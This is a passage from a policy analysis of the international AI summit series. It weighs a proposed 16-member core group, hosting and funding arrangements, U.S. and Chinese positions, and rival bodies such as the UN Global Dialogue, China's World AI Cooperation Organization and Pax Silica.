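Two tracks might have helped in Paris. France could have used the wider track to announce its investments, and the companies' safety frameworks would have had a place on the official programme. But the plan leaves the host with the final say over what its summit produces, so a host that had lost interest in safety could still have neglected it. Two tracks also would not have made the United States sign a text it disliked.

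Bidding works best when several governments want to host. The proposal takes the idea from the climate conferences, where the contest between Türkiye and Australia shows that bidding can also cause long disputes. If no government bids, as seems to have happened in the London Process after 2017, the core group has nothing to vote on. The AI plan has no fallback venue like the climate treaty's and no agreed hosting order like the G7's. The proposal considers a fixed rotation but notes the risk that the turn might fall to a government that is not ready.

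The plan also lets only core members bid to host. Switzerland is not on the list of 16, so it could not have hosted the 2027 summit, even though Velasco and colleagues recommend neutral venues because they make it easier for the major AI powers to attend. The list has no African or Latin American country either, so hosting would never rotate to those regions. Letting countries outside the core group bid would be a simple solution to both problems.

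A troika formed today would consist of India, Switzerland and the Emirates. None of them founded the series, and India would pass on an agenda about access and development. A troika helps each host continue whatever its predecessor was working on, so it would not reliably protect the subject of the Bletchley summit. The plan would give that job to the committee that keeps the roadmap. Such committees can also cause resentment, as Russia's complaints about the nuclear summits' previous hosts suggest.

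The earlier cases better support the technical meetings, because the AI institutes have kept testing systems together while the summits changed subject. Such meetings can still lapse, as officials in the Nuclear Security Contact Group were also supposed to meet every year and stopped. But they had no further summit to prepare for, whereas leaders would expect results from the AI officials by a set date.

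De Zoete soon decided that even yearly summits were too infrequent. After Paris, he called for one every six months because companies were now releasing new models every quarter, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter*. A technical meeting halfway between the New Delhi and Geneva summits would have fallen in October 2026.

### Who would pay, and who would come

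The plan has no budget, but money is unlikely to be the main difficulty. Brookings' minimum for a new international body is $5 million to $7 million a year, or about $310,000 to $440,000 for each of 16 members, and a small team would probably cost less.

Deciding where the staff would work is harder. The OECD already supports G7 projects, but China is not an OECD member. Velasco and colleagues also warn that whoever houses a secretariat may gain influence over it. To avoid the Global Partnership on AI's trouble with sharing costs, a permanent team would need a legal body, like the foundation behind the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, that could employ people and accept contributions from several countries.

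The American government might accept a core group if it stayed informal. Brookings researchers who attended the New Delhi summit took the American endorsement of its declaration as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal structures for governing AI worldwide. Washington would probably find a steering committee that set the agenda for several years too formal.

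China's position is also uncertain. It has endorsed most of the summits' declarations but is not in the network of AI safety institutes. The 2025 memo warned that relying heavily on that network could make China feel excluded. Five of the memo's authors worked at institutes in China or at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, but none of them co-wrote the 2026 review. Their absence may indicate very little about the government's views.

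How much the group needs both the United States and China depends on its purpose. In its first report, the UN's new scientific panel found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%, according to Tanner and colleagues. An agreement among the other 14 members to limit the most advanced systems would therefore cover at most about a tenth of that computing power. But those members could still publish research and develop tests without either country.

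A quarrel between the two could also halt a group that depended on both, as a quarrel halted the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism. The AI plan reduces this risk by making the two rivals ordinary members alongside 14 others. Members would vote on hosts, but the plan has no rule for adopting agreements. If the group required consensus, either country could block an agreement.

A formal group might drive away the leaders whose presence gives the summit series its weight. IAPS reports that more than 20 heads of state and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic came to New Delhi without any fixed rules. The G7's attendance record suggests that a fixed membership does not necessarily deter leaders. But the G7 is less than half the size of the proposed core group, and the G20, which is closer in size, has a worse attendance record.

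The effect probably depends on which part of the work becomes formal. Few presidents would object to a small office that kept records and prepared technical meetings, but they might object to a committee that took over the agenda, because choosing the subject is one of the private benefits of hosting. The wider track would restore some of that benefit, since the host would control it and could use it to present national projects.

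### The case for more members and a public record

Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda took part at Bletchley, but none is on the list of 16. Choosing members by capability suits the testing of advanced systems. But the countries where companies build these systems would then decide how to govern them, while other countries affected by the results could only attend the wider track. That could cause the same trouble as the nuclear summits' guest list did.

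Others want more people from outside government to take part. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* argues that ideas such as AI sovereignty lose their meaning without active involvement from civil society, because governments can claim sovereignty while building essential services on private systems they cannot audit. The UN's first dialogue on AI was open to every country, but it "left industry and citizens outside the room", according to Emrys Schoemaker of the Geneva Graduate Institute.

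Broadening the summits may not always weaken their attention to safety. The consultations before the UN dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This is only rough evidence, because respondents chose to take part. But it implies that inviting another 50 governments and inviting another 50 research or campaign groups could move the agenda in opposite directions.

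Civil society's most practical demand is for a record of what governments and companies have promised. Participants in the Global Network Initiative workshop wanted the public register, reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. They discussed a traffic-light rating, which is already used to follow up on UN reviews of countries' human rights. The Asian group suggested that anyone proposing a summit session should have to say who would be responsible for each commitment and how it would be reviewed. The North American group hoped for yearly reviews with named members, but admitted that a simple tracker would be easier to start with.

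Some Swiss consultations reached similar conclusions. *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), by GenAI Zürich and the ICT4Peace Foundation, recommends a few practical tools that other countries could reuse, with a credible way to follow up on them, and advises against attempting a universal treaty.

Switzerland could publish a register in Geneva without waiting for a core group to form. Most governments at the nuclear summits reported on their voluntary pledges, so participants might well cooperate. Keeping the register up to date in 2028 would be harder. A permanent team of two or three people could do this, and supporters of both a small core group and a wider summit want it done.

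### Other groups competing for leaders

Even before the Paris summit, Velasco pointed out that senior people were already expected at six other yearly events that dealt with AI, from the G7 to the World Economic Forum, and could not attend them all. The choice has since become harder. In about six weeks in the summer of 2026, the G7 leaders met AI executives in Évian, the UN held its first dialogue in Geneva, and China held its own AI conference in Shanghai. A new UN-backed commission also began work. Its members, about 44 in all, include the presidents or prime ministers of several countries and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Latin American participants in the Global Network Initiative workshop called "summit proliferation" a problem in its own right.

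Three of the newer bodies matter most for the AI summits, because between them they offer every government another place to go.

| | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | World AI Cooperation Organization | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | None; El Salvador and Estonia chaired in 2026 | China | United States |
| Members | All 193 UN member states | 29 founding members, July 2026 | 24 signatories, June 2026 |
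| Basis | General Assembly resolution | Treaty | Non-binding declaration |
| Main subject | AI governance in general | Cooperation on AI and access to it | Supply chains for AI, chips and minerals |

**The UN dialogue.** The General Assembly created the dialogue in 2025 to follow up on the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Geneva AI Governance Week* (2026) lists the dialogue's four themes as the opportunities and effects of AI, unequal access to it, safety, and human rights. More than 4,200 people attended the first session on 6 and 7 July, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). UN Secretary-General António Guterres said there that his priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, which follows UN negotiations. The American government sent a White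 House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption.

Tanner and colleagues describe a discussion among policy specialists two weeks later, in which several saw the dialogue as the first real chance for governments of poorer countries to shape the rules for AI, while others found it abstract. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The Geneva AI summit is the following month, so governments will have to prepare for two general meetings on AI at almost the same time.

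The UN's scientific panel has more time, with a three-year remit. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa. They declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. If Britain stopped supporting the safety report, the panel could take over some of the report's work. But the panel covers topics from supercomputers to culture, so it might give less attention to the most advanced systems.

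China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The signatories include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The organisation's stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) confirms that the agreement is a treaty and that the headquarters will be in Shanghai.

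China's organisation will thus have the founding treaty and permanent seat that the AI summits lack, but it may not achieve more. The specialists in July noted that it had no Western members, few from Africa and no clear commitments, and described it as mostly a matter of appearances. They thought Chinese companies had done more for other countries by releasing models that anyone can download.

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to protect supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and the European Union, joined at its second summit in June 2026. A separate statement in favour of AI-led growth has 35 signatories, including the United States. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, told the summit there was "no ceiling to technology", according to IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations*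 (2026).

The group has since become somewhat more organised. In November, ten countries, including the United States and India, signed a further declaration that treats protecting these supply chains as a shared task, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions. The State Department has also offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a trial in Panama's ports.

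Members hope for a benefit that outsiders may not get, which in Olson's terms is a strong reason to join. Many want assurances that they will keep access to the best American models, after an order from Washington in June led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. The benefit is uncertain because the United States can also cut off access, as the order showed.

### One vanguard, several, or none

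These groups leave governments with three broad options for international work on AI, although they can combine them.

One option is a single core group that includes both the United States and China, as the 2025 plan proposed. Only this option could produce an agreement that limits dangerous systems and covers most of the world's computing power. It is also the hardest to create, because each government now leads its own group.

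Another option is to have several competing vanguards. Governments are already moving in this direction, and some of the specialists in July feared that Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation would encourage people to see all AI governance as a contest between two camps. Competition lets other countries ask each side for better terms. It is much less useful against a risk that crosses borders, since neither camp can protect itself by setting rules only for its own members. The camps are not exclusive so far. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Chinese treaty in July.

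The third option is a universal forum with no leading group. The UN dialogue comes closest, and two small states were able to chair it because the UN supplied the staff and the venue did not depend on a country volunteering to host. It has the broadest claim to represent everyone. But if the United States and China disagree, a forum of 193 states has little means of getting either to change course. One of the specialists thought the UN would do best to bring existing groups together without creating new rules itself.

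The AI summits are in a weak position among these groups if they concentrate on access and development, because the UN and China address much the same subject through more permanent institutions. None of the three newer bodies focuses mainly on the safety of the most advanced systems. Velasco and colleagues still want the summits to focus on that, and a core group would give the governments that care most about it a reason to keep attending.

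Such a group could start with a subject narrow enough for Washington and Beijing to work on together. The specialists mentioned two: how to respond when someone misuses a model that anyone can download, and how to report risks that AI creates for the financial system. They doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the two governments first cooperated on a subject like these.
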